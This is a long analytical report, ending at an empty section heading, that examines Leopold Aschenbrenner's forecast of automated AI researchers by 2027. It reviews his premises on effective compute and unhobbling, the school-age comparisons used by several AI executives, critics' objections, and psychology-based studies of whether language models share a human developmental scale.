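# Would a second jump as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4 produce automated AI researchers?

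## The argument that one more jump produces an automated AI researcher

OpenAI released the large language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2019, 2020 and 2023. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. OpenAI trained each of the three with far more computation than the one before, and their abilities rose quickly. GPT-2 could sometimes write a few coherent sentences in a row. GPT-3 could write a coherent story several paragraphs long, correct grammar and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated programs, and it outscored most American high-school students on the exams they take.

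In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this history in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and he expected a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He argued that this jump could plausibly produce an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, including choosing what to work on.

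### Orders of magnitude, effective compute and unhobbling

An order of magnitude, which Aschenbrenner shortens to OOM, is a factor of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and a threefold increase is about half of one.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, then training with the same amount of computation as before gives one more order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. If they also use ten times as much computation, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two OOMs. Aschenbrenner adds up these gains over a period of years and looks at how much models improved the last time effective compute grew by that much. He calls this counting the OOMs.

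Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a trained model use ability it already has. He gives the example of a hard math problem, which a person will usually get wrong if they have to blurt out the first answer that comes to mind, but may get right with scratch paper. For years people had language models answer immediately. When they began prompting the models to write out their reasoning step by step, scores rose without any change to the underlying model. His other examples of unhobbling are the training on human feedback that turned raw text predictors into usable chatbots, tools such as a web browser, and the ability to work from longer texts.

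The first chapter of Situational Awareness reports how GPT-4 performed when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on tasks that require a model to act over several steps. The base version (the model as it came out of its main training on text) succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released succeeded on 20 per cent. By mid-2024, the same base model with better follow-up training, tools and surrounding software reached nearly 40 per cent.

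### Aschenbrenner and his forecast

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of confidential information, a charge he contests, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*. Two months later he published the series, which runs to 50,000 words and 165 pages, according to Axios (2024), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. He wrote that he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. By then he was starting an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him on the day of publication, summarized the forecast as "unhobblings + scaling = 2027 AGI" in the notes to *Leopold Aschenbrenner*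 (2024).

Aschenbrenner uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs, meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This job matters most to him because he thinks automating it would speed up AI research itself. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of the series, he argues that this could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The later chapters, on security, rivalry with China and a government AI project, all assume that AI research will be automated.

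Aschenbrenner has kept to roughly the same timetable. In November 2026 he told investors to expect full superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026), which relies on other outlets' accounts of the letter. He also expects Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to automate 95 per cent of the company's research work by November 2027, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*.

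Aschenbrenner has a personal and financial stake in the forecast. A column in the Hindustan Times, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, notes that Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets and that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The fund turned $100 million into about $40 billion, by the column's figures, and then lost 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. These results came largely from bets on the prices of companies that make chips and software. They are some evidence of how much computing hardware the industry will buy, but almost none of whether more computing would turn a model with a high-schooler's abilities into one with an expert's.

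### The six premises

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected it to rise by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000. To illustrate, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a company with 100,000 times the effective compute could train a model of the same quality in little more than a minute.

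From these totals to an automated researcher the argument takes six steps. He does not number them himself, but the chapters need all of them:

1. GPT-2 to GPT-4 was a step from preschooler to smart high-schooler.
2. Inputs will grow as much again.
3. Equal growth in inputs brings an equal step in ability.
4. An equal step up from high-schooler lands at PhD or expert level.
5. With unhobbling, an expert-level model becomes a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that a company can take on like a remote employee and that finishes projects of several weeks without close supervision.
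6. AI research is work such a worker can do.

Aschenbrenner often says that his conclusion requires only a belief in straight lines on a graph. The lines are in premises 2 and 3 and plot inputs against time and performance against inputs. Much of the public debate about his essay has been about whether they will stay straight. This report grants both premises until the section on whether the second jump has come. That is generous, because the low end of his forecast for the second jump is 3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, while his smallest figure for the first jump is 4.5 orders, a factor of about 30,000. In his low case, then, the second jump is about thirty times too small to match the first, and only his best guess and the cases above it support premise 2.

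If we grant the lines, models at the end of 2027 will be better than GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 was better than GPT-2. Reaching a conclusion about PhDs also requires premises 1 and 4, which translate a difference between models into a difference between people. Aschenbrenner supports premise 1 with examples of what impressed people about each model and with exam results. He offers much less for premise 4. He says that covering the same gap again would likely lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field, and adds, half in jest, that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child. A preschooler of four takes about thirteen years to become a school-leaver of seventeen, while the models took four. Another four years at the same rate would bring the "child" to about thirty, an age at which many researchers have a doctorate.

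Premise 5 is the step from a model that gives expert answers to one that does an employee's work. For this step, Aschenbrenner relies on further unhobbling that would give the model familiarity with the company, the ability to reason for long stretches and the use of a computer. Premise 6 rests on his view that an AI researcher's job is fairly straightforward and involves no physical work.

It is hard to tell how strong a conclusion Aschenbrenner draws. In the opening pages of the first chapter of Situational Awareness, he calls an automated researcher by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Near the end, he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." The first claim could survive doubts about several premises, since an outcome can be plausible without being likely. The second needs every premise to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. Someone who granted premises 2 and 3 and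 gave each of the other four a probability of 80 per cent would reach the conclusion with a probability of about 41 per cent if the four were independent. They are surely not independent (a model of real expert quality would probably be easier to turn into a worker), so that person's probability would be higher. But Aschenbrenner attaches no probability to any step, and a reader who finds each one reasonable can easily become more confident in the conclusion than the premises justify.

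### What Aschenbrenner concedes

He writes that comparing AI abilities with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but he finds the school-age comparison informative anyway. He also grants that GPT-4 was uneven, much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. He argues that the raw intelligence was mostly there but that hobbling hid it. If he is right, the unevenness should shrink as unhobbling proceeds.

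Aschenbrenner said the error bars on the whole forecast were large. The risk he discussed at most length was a shortage of training data. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one large public archive of the web contained about 30 trillion after deduplication. Training on the same text again helps only for a while, and after about sixteen passes the returns fall to almost nothing. Aschenbrenner thought there was a very real chance that the data shortage would stall progress, though he expected companies to find a way through, perhaps by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems. He also said that unhobbling might not go far enough, producing only "expert chatbots" instead of the expert coworkers he had forecast. In that case, premises 1 to 4 would all be true but the conclusion would be false.

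In an addendum to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner explains that he used to doubt short timelines, but changed his mind when he saw that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than calendar years. He reasons that nobody knows how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, but the world is passing through them unusually fast this decade, so AGI is more likely to arrive this decade than in any other. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the school-age comparison. But it fits poorly with premise 4, because someone who doesn't know how many orders of magnitude AGI requires doesn't know that five more will be enough. Aschenbrenner concedes this when he writes that AGI may be a long way off if the present scale-up falls short.

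The second chapter also qualifies the final step of the argument. Aschenbrenner expects a long tail of abilities that are hard to automate, with systems that are better than the best engineers at coding but still have blind spots in other parts of the job. In his slower scenario, a proto-engineer arrives in 2026 or 2027, systems automate more than 90 per cent of research in 2027 or 2028, and full automation follows a little later. The figure in his 2026 letter, 95 per cent by November 2027, is close to that timeline. By his own definition, a system that does 95 per cent of the job is not yet an automated AI researcher, and he warns that the parts left to people quickly become the bottleneck.

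### Whether the jump or the unhobbling does the work

Aschenbrenner writes in the first chapter that the remote worker will probably need somewhat better base models than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better", because so much of the gain lies in fixing the basic ways models are still hobbled. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If he is right, a model slightly better than GPT-4 would be enough without a second jump, provided it could learn how a company works, stay on a task for weeks and use a computer. Premise 5 then depends much more on unhobbling than on the jump, and premises 1 to 4, which take up most of the chapter, are hardly needed to reach a remote worker.

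This helps the forecast in one respect. If the case for a remote worker never depended on reaching expert level, showing that the school-age comparison is worthless does little to weaken it. But counting orders of magnitude then no longer supports the forecast either, and the main thing the counting supplied was the date. Unhobbling has no trend line. Aschenbrenner calls it the hardest category to quantify and leaves it out of his totals, and the conversions he cites vary widely. One survey put the gain from such techniques at 5 to 30 times the effective compute on many benchmarks. In another study, people preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a model able to reason for the equivalent of months might gain as much as it would from 3 more orders of magnitude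 of effective compute in training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But this assumes that a relationship found in a board game holds for language models.

His argument can be read as consistent, because in the second chapter he describes remote workers as intelligent as the smartest humans, which is a higher standard than a remote worker of ordinary ability. On this reading, an automated AI researcher needs both unhobbling, which lets the model work on its own, and the jump, which makes the work good enough for research. This is the most sensible reading, but it requires two quite different kinds of progress by the end of 2027, and he has a trend for only one of them.

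The first jump had the same mixture. GPT-2 was a raw text predictor, while the GPT-4 that people compared with a high-schooler was a chatbot that had been through extensive further training. Aschenbrenner lists "major" unhobbling gains beside the 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, so part of the improvement from preschooler to high-schooler came from gains his count leaves out. He does not estimate how much.

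## Preschooler, elementary schooler, high-schooler: what the comparison rests on

Premise 1 is that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Premise 4 adds the same distance again above the high-schooler, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the labels measuring ability. He gives evidence for each label, but the kind of evidence changes from the lower labels to the higher ones.

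### The evidence for each label

For GPT-2, he relies on a few samples that people found striking in 2019. One was a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, which he admits was "very-cherry-picked". Another was a paragraph about the American Civil War, the best of ten attempts. GPT-2 also did acceptably on very basic reading-comprehension questions. But he notes that its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and that it could hardly count to five.

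The counting claim is shaky, because Aschenbrenner supports it with a single list of favourite animals that Janelle Shane, of the blog AI Weirdness, got from GPT-2. In another of her lists, in AI Weirdness' *GPT-2*, the entries are numbered by year, and GPT-2 kept them in order from the thirteenth to the twenty-fifth before it skipped the twenty-sixth and the twenty-eighth. How well GPT-2 seemed to count or write depended on the sample.

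A real preschooler's abilities are quite different from GPT-2's. Few four-year-olds can read and none write about the Civil War, but almost all can hold a conversation and remember it the next day. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim otherwise. He says GPT-2's feats would have been impressive in a preschooler, which is a judgement about how surprised an adult would be. He says GPT-3's feats would "perhaps" have been impressive in an elementary schooler. GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a new sentence after a simple instruction, write basic poems and very simple code, and do very basic arithmetic. It could also write marketing copy designed to rank well in search engines, which nobody expects of a nine-year-old.

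For GPT-4, Aschenbrenner shifts to relying mainly on exam results, though he still lists things that impressed people, such as sophisticated code and difficult competition maths. GPT-4 outscored the vast majority of high-schoolers on the SAT, the American college-admissions test, and on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover college-level material taught in high schools. Exam percentiles are better evidence than samples because other people can check them. But he gives no percentiles for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so he has no common measure for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4.

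He does cite percentiles for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released less than a year before GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often scored well below the median test-taker, and GPT-4 often scored near the top. Much of the improvement on exams therefore took less than a year, unlike a child's steady progress through school.

If Aschenbrenner had applied the exam standard consistently, he would have placed GPT-4 above high school. GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the 88th on the law-school admission test and the 99th on the verbal part of the test for graduate-school applicants, according to an interview published by the University of Rochester. Law graduates take the bar exam, and college students and graduates take the other two. On exams alone, GPT-4 was at the level of a newly qualified lawyer, so a second jump would start from there. Aschenbrenner sensibly picked a lower label, probably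 because he knew that GPT-4 could not do a lawyer's work, but this means he was judging by something other than exams.

### Other people's ladders

Executives at AI companies have made similar comparisons with different labels. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024, four days after Aschenbrenner published. Digital Trends quotes her as putting GPT-3 at "toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-schooler. She expected PhD-level intelligence within a couple of years and, when the interviewer pressed her for a date, said a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

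Murati limited her PhD-level claim to "specific tasks", and the college's account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), keeps those words. A widely shared post on X left them out and said the next generation would be PhD-level. An opinion piece in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), argued that "PhD-level" apparently meant a higher score on GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine.

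Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar comparison on Lex Fridman's podcast in late 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said models had been at the level of a high-school student in 2022 and of an undergraduate in 2023, and were starting to reach PhD level, though he added that one could "quibble with what tasks and for what". To explain what he meant by "PhD or professional level", he cited the results of OpenAI's o1 model in graduate-level science and maths, and progress on SWE-bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks. The best score on SWE-bench had risen from 3 or 4 per cent to about 50 per cent in ten months. That was very fast progress, but most people who do such tasks for a living have no doctorate.

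Amodei has since applied these labels differently. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said models were at the level of a smart high-school student "a couple years ago", roughly when he had earlier put them at undergraduate level. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models were beginning to do PhD and professional work and had gone beyond it in code. Outside coding, this was about the same label he had given models fifteen months before, so it didn't reflect how much they had improved in between. Perhaps "PhD level" covers a very wide range, or perhaps he uses the phrase loosely.

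Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a third version at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He said GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert "in any topic", as quoted in BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) made a more modest claim, that the model matches or beats experts in roughly half the cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including sales and logistics. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". Altman had a product to sell, as did Elon Musk, who a month earlier had called his own chatbot, Grok, better than PhD level in everything.

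| Speaker | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | elementary schooler | smart high-schooler | PhD or expert by the end of 2027 |
| Murati, June 2024 | toddler | smart high-schooler | PhD for specific tasks in about a year and a half |
| Amodei, late 2024 | no label | undergraduate (for 2023, no model named) | PhD level, beginning in 2024 |
| Altman, August 2025 | high-school student | college student | PhD-level expert, with GPT-5 |

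Altman rates both GPT-3 and GPT-4 one level higher than Aschenbrenner does. For GPT-3, he may have had the later chat version in mind, since he described what it was like to talk to, while Aschenbrenner says he means the "clunky old GPT-3" and not GPT-3.5. That doesn't explain the difference over GPT-4, which both men had used heavily, or the gap between Murati and Altman, who worked at the same company.

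### Three times the pace of a child

Aschenbrenner turns the labels into a rate when he remarks that AI develops at about three times the speed of a child. Going from age four to seventeen in four years means 3.25 years of childhood per calendar year, and at that rate the "child" would be thirty by 2027.

The rate is much less certain than this suggests, because an elementary schooler can be anything from about five to eleven. If GPT-3 was like a six-year-old, the models gained two years of childhood between 2019 and 2020 and then almost four a year until GPT-4, so progress sped up. If it was like an eleven-year-old, they gained seven in the first year and then only two a year, so progress slowed down.

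The rival ladders widen the range of implied rates. If a toddler is 2, an elementary schooler 8, a high-schooler 17 and a college student 21, then in the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 the models' equivalent age rose by nine years on Aschenbrenner's ladder, fifteen on Murati's and four on Altman's. Those rates are 3, 5 and 1.3 times a child's. Four more years at the same rates would bring the equivalent age to 29, 37 or 26.

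Amodei has given a reason to doubt that models develop the way children do. Companies train models on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, and he suggested to Patel that this training sits somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He also said that models have no equivalent of some kinds of human learning. He still finds the school-age comparison useful as a rough way to tell people how far models have come, and it does little harm when used that way. Aschenbrenner relies on it more heavily, because he uses it to predict the next level.

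### The missing rungs above high school

The three projected ages, 26, 29 and 37, are all adult ages, and you can't tell much about what adults can do from their age. Children of the same age are in the same grade and learn roughly the same things, so "elementary schooler" and "high-schooler" work as rough levels of general ability. After high school, people train for different jobs, and most thirty-year-olds have no doctorate. "PhD" and "expert" therefore belong to a second scale, based on training and selection rather than age, which Aschenbrenner treats as the next grade after high school. If the "child" kept growing for eight years after GPT-4 instead of four, it would be 43. That age has no meaning for a model, and an age of thirty has no more meaning just because it happens to match a young researcher's.

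Aschenbrenner's own evidence shows how narrow the second scale is. People with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80 per cent on GPQA, while people with PhDs in other sciences score barely above chance, even with more than half an hour and the use of Google. A doctorate in biology therefore doesn't make someone a PhD-level chemist in any useful sense. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored about 60 per cent when researchers took its most common answer from 32 attempts. GPT-4, its contemporary, scored about 50 per cent by mid-2024. Models that he would presumably have called high-schoolers were therefore already doing better on this test than nearly all science PhDs do outside their own fields.

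On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, scores can reverse the order of educational levels. In the paper that introduced the test, a computer-science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, scored 90 per cent. GPT-4 scored 53 per cent in early 2023. That puts it above the PhD student and below the medallist, so a MATH score is a poor guide to the level of schooling a model has reached.

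This also counts partly in Aschenbrenner's favor. If an expert differs from a bright high-school graduate mainly in having studied one field for years, then a model that has read most of the published literature might cover that part of the distance with perhaps much less than a second full jump. But a doctorate also involves working for several years on a problem that nobody has solved, and finding out that the first plan was wrong. That is much closer to an AI researcher's work than answering multiple-choice questions, which don't test it. So a model could need much less progress to match an expert's knowledge than to match an expert's research ability.

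### What Marcus and Kannegieter objected to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded within a day. In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus (2024) wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high-schooler, some worse, and very few reliably. He would not hire it, even with a robot body, for most jobs that high-school students do, such as lifeguarding or working in a restaurant or grocery store. He also criticized Aschenbrenner's chart, which has effective compute on the left axis and the school labels on the right. Only Aschenbrenner's choice determines where each label sits, so Marcus thought the chart assumed its conclusion.

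The point about the axis is correct, and the differences between the ladders confirm it. The point about jobs is weaker, because a lifeguard needs to swim and watch a pool, while Aschenbrenner's forecast concerns work that people can do on a computer, and he allows that robotics may take longer. Marcus gave a better example in the same paragraph. Smart high-schoolers sometimes compete at science fairs with original ideas, or design and build a computer system on their own, and as far as he knew GPT-4 had done neither. Both are small versions of an AI researcher's job. Premise 1 is a claim about GPT-4, so what later models have done doesn't affect it, and on original work GPT-4 was well short of a smart high-schooler.

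Trent Kannegieter, writing in Lawfare that August, went through the failures in more detail. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that if models were really as smart as high-schoolers, they would already be handling far more of the jobs high-schoolers do. Instead they could not drive, and a car dealership that used one for customer service had suffered a viral embarrassment. One had suggested glue to thicken pizza sauce, and lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that models had made up. He also listed results from controlled tests:

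- Models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" could not complete "B is", and did no better than if they had picked a random name.
- GPT-4 never got above 10 per cent accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits.
- Models could write a piece of code but failed when asked for a simple change that relied on the same principles.
- The best model scored 43 per cent on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that involve no language. People averaged 84 per cent.

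Kannegieter's stronger conclusion was that language models can't reason and only match patterns from their training data. His more general one was that a model's strengths and weaknesses are so unlike a person's that placing both on one scale hides what limits the model. A typical high-schooler, he wrote, can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can almost certainly avoid inventing court cases.

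### Whether anything could refute the reply

Aschenbrenner had already answered this kind of objection by claiming that hobbling hid most of GPT-4's intelligence, and he had some good evidence. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, but between 14 and 23 per cent inside Devin, software that let it plan and act over many steps. Further training after release raised GPT-4's score on MATH from about 50 to 72 per cent. With only a dictionary and a grammar in its input, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person could from the same materials. So at least some models had abilities that a simple question did not bring out.

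The difficulty is that the reply can explain away any failure. Its defenders can say the ability was there all along if somebody finds a fix, and that the fix hasn't come yet if nobody does. Without a limit on how long a fix may take or how much it may cost, the reply is compatible with anything GPT-4 might do. Patel told Amodei that people who explain AI's modest economic effect by slow adoption have a similar habit of calling it a diffusion problem when a model can't do something. He suggested comparing models with people, whom companies hire every day although they are harder to bring into a firm than software. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents. A teenager in a new job is also lost after five minutes, but learns enough to be useful within days. GPT-4 could use whatever fitted in its input but kept none of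 it for the next conversation, so it may have lacked an ability rather than a briefing.

The reply can be tested by holding the model fixed and improving everything around it. METR did this in its tests of GPT-4, which eventually completed nearly 40 per cent of the tasks. That confirms that much of the model's ability had been hidden. Companies then moved on to newer models, so nobody learned how many of the remaining tasks GPT-4 could have completed after a few more years of such improvements.

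A second test is how much computation a gain requires. Aschenbrenner describes unhobbling as techniques that often use only a fraction of the computation that went into the original training. When a technique that uses little computation produces a large gain, as asking for step-by-step reasoning does, it probably releases something the model already had. That is harder to say of a gain that keeps growing with more training. Amodei told Patel that scores on maths contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards success. Each tenfold increase in that training therefore adds roughly the same amount. Models gain abilities in the same way during their first training on text, so calling this unhobbling stretches the term. By that standard, the modest version of the reply, that GPT-4 could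 do more than it first appeared, has held up. The version that premise 1 requires, that GPT-4 already had most of a smart high-schooler's intelligence, has much weaker support, because so much of the later improvement came from training new models for longer.

Several of Kannegieter's examples no longer hold. In December 2024, four months after his article, OpenAI announced that a preview version of its o3 model had scored 87.5 per cent on the ARC puzzles, slightly above the human average he cited, though it used a great deal of computation. Long arithmetic was a hobble in Aschenbrenner's sense, since ChatGPT could already run code in 2024 and a short program does the sum exactly. SWE-bench mostly tests changes to existing code, and Amodei says that models now write at least 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, though this is a company's claim about its own product and he calls it a weak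 criterion himself. All this is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't reason, but weaker evidence against Kannegieter's forecast, because he had said that the obstacles could all be solved and would take new tools and more time.

Other items on his list are still open, or were never about GPT-4's intelligence. Driving has little to do with a language model. The "A is B" result is about how training stores facts, so high puzzle scores don't settle it. Altman promised fewer hallucinations (confident falsehoods) from GPT-5, but a researcher who builds each experiment on the last needs them to be very rare.

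His more general point has held up better than his examples. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on ten areas of human cognition, using tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-4 got 27 per cent of the way to the paper's standard for AGI and GPT-5 got 57 per cent, a very large gain in about two and a half years. But GPT-5 was still strong in areas that depend on knowledge and critically weak in others, above all in storing new long-term memories, which healthy preschoolers, elementary schoolers and high-schoolers can all do. Aschenbrenner had put the lack of long-term memory first on his list of hobbles in June 2024. Companies had strong commercial reasons to fix it, but sixteen months later they had not.

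## Whether people and language models share one scale of ability

A school level is useful because it predicts abilities that nobody has tested. If a teacher hears that a new pupil works at the level of a typical ten-year-old, she can expect the pupil to tell the time and follow a written recipe, but not to manage algebra. Aschenbrenner's "high-schooler" label likewise has to predict what GPT-4 could do beyond the exams, and his "PhD" label has to predict that a later model could do research in addition to passing graduate tests. Psychologists know fairly well why such predictions succeed for people, and since 2023 several groups have tested whether models meet the same conditions.

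### What makes a mental age informative

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon introduced the idea of mental age in the early 1900s to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. They noted the age at which most children could do each of a series of tasks, then assigned each child a mental age based on the tasks that child could do. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has a mental age of ten. The first intelligence quotients (IQs) were mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so this child's IQ would be 125.

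Modern IQ tests compare each person with others of the same age. Test makers try a new test on a large sample of people and set the average score in each age group at 100, so a bright preschooler and a bright high-schooler can have the same IQ. The steps on Aschenbrenner's ladder are mental ages, since growing from a preschooler into a high-schooler doesn't normally raise a child's IQ.

A mental age or an IQ predicts abilities outside the test because human abilities are correlated. People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at mental arithmetic, puzzles and remembering strings of digits. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which psychologists now call *g*, accounts for much of this pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to these correlations, not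 to the number of things a person can do.

Children also acquire abilities in a fairly fixed order. They talk before they read and count before they multiply, so an adult who sees a child multiply can infer many earlier skills without checking them. Test norms also apply only to people who resemble the sample. A vocabulary test normed on native English speakers will underrate a clever child who began learning English last year. A language model differs from any human sample much more than that child does, and the norms will usually overrate it because it is trained on so much text.

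### A mental age for GPT-4

In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the mental age of language models. They used Jean Piaget's theory that children pass through four stages, from an infant's discovery that a hidden object still exists to reasoning from hypotheses, which begins at about age twelve. They chose ten abilities from these stages and built a test of 1,220 multiple-choice questions. An easy question asks whether a ball is still on the table after somebody covers it with a cloth. A harder one gives rules about which activities must come before others and asks for a plan that obeys them.

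To convert scores into ages, Wang and colleagues collected questionnaires from 207 people aged 6 to 20 and kept 141, discarding those completed too fast to be credible. They fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the 141 and tested it on the other 28 or so. Its predicted ages had a rank correlation of 0.94 with these people's real ages, where 1 would mean it ranked everyone in the right order.

The formula gave GPT-3.5 an age of 16.1 and GPT-4 an age of 20.0, against 21.5 for human adults. The results give no age for GPT-2, but its scores were close to those of OPT-125M, a small model with an age of 4.8. This is the best independent support for premise 1, because a method unrelated to Aschenbrenner's also found that models went from roughly a preschooler's age to a young adult's. His label for GPT-4 is about three years lower than the formula's, a small difference compared with the gap between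 Murati's ladder and Altman's.

The ages at both ends are poorly supported, however. Nobody under six took the test, so the figure of 4.8 is extrapolated from the formula. GPT-2's result also depends on how Wang and colleagues posed the questions. On their scale, guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100. GPT-2 averaged about 8 when they compared the probabilities it assigned to each complete answer, and about −8 when they had it choose a letter.

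The published scores and weights imply that a perfect set of answers on the test would get an age score of about 23. A model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute could therefore score at most three years above GPT-4, however capable it was.

A single mental age also doesn't show how much a model's scores vary between tasks. GPT-4 scored 99.4 on drawing conclusions from stated assumptions, where adults scored 100, and it beat the adults on questions about what another person would want. On planning, though, it scored 59.4 and the adults scored 95.6. GPT-3.5 had a mental age of sixteen but scored 6.7 on planning, barely better than guessing. Asking it to reason step by step raised that score only to 9.8.

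Further training on dialogue and human feedback also raised the age of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 7.3 years to 10.3, although the versions with and without this training answered in different formats. A child would not gain three years from a course in conversation. The increase looks like unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, so the formula's age partly reflects how readily a model turns its ability into an answer.

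### The order in which models acquire abilities

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the order that children follow in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. Children first grasp that people can like different things, then learn to judge what someone knows from what that person has seen, and only later understand false beliefs and hidden feelings. The test has 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology, written as short scenes with four possible answers. Each of 22 models answered every question five times, with the options in different positions.

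Qwen-7B-Chat, an early model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost reversed the order in which children master six tasks. From the task children master first to the one they master last, it scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 per cent. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, scored 62 per cent on the task about seeing and knowing, which children master early, and 96 per cent on the one about hidden emotions, which they master late. A child who succeeds on the late task is very unlikely to fail the early one, but the same inference does not hold for GPT-5.1.

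Another group of questions asked what someone else can perceive in a shared scene. The models' median score was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although the people who checked the questions all agreed on the answers. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn about minds from how people write about feelings, whereas children start from seeing and acting.

The reversal is less complete than it sounds. In GPT-5.1 it comes mainly from a dip on one task, and overall scores rose from around 50 per cent for the Llama 2 models to more than 80 per cent for the best models of late 2025. No children took this version of the test, which uses written descriptions where the original tasks often let a child look at something. Tong and colleagues also required models to answer with a letter straight away, one of the conditions Aschenbrenner calls hobbling. GPT-5.1 might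 have done better on the seeing task with time to reason, so its 62 per cent is good evidence of how well it answers immediately but weaker evidence of the best it can do.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied models partway through training and found an order closer to the human one. They tested publicly released copies of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, saved at many points in training, on 192 short stories about false beliefs. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, in some versions while he is out. The model has to predict where David will look for it. They also asked factual questions, such as where the object was at the end.

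The largest OLMo 2 model generally got the plain questions right earlier in training than the questions about beliefs, and it got them right more often. One would expect the same of a child, who has to follow a scene before working out how it looks to somebody else. Model size and the amount of training text both mattered. The Pythia models, which were trained on far less text, stayed at chance whatever their size.

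But the model's understanding of the stories was incoherent. It could often track the belief of the character who had first put the object away, yet it could not reliably name that character. When the question contained the word "thinks", it tended to pick the object's old location even for the character who had just moved it. A child who understood false beliefs would be unlikely to make that mistake. Rivière and colleagues also estimate that performance rose above chance only after training on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. These models are small and far weaker than GPT-4, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Still, they suggest that a model can pass through stages in the right order without having the abilities a child has at each stage.

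### Norming a model against children

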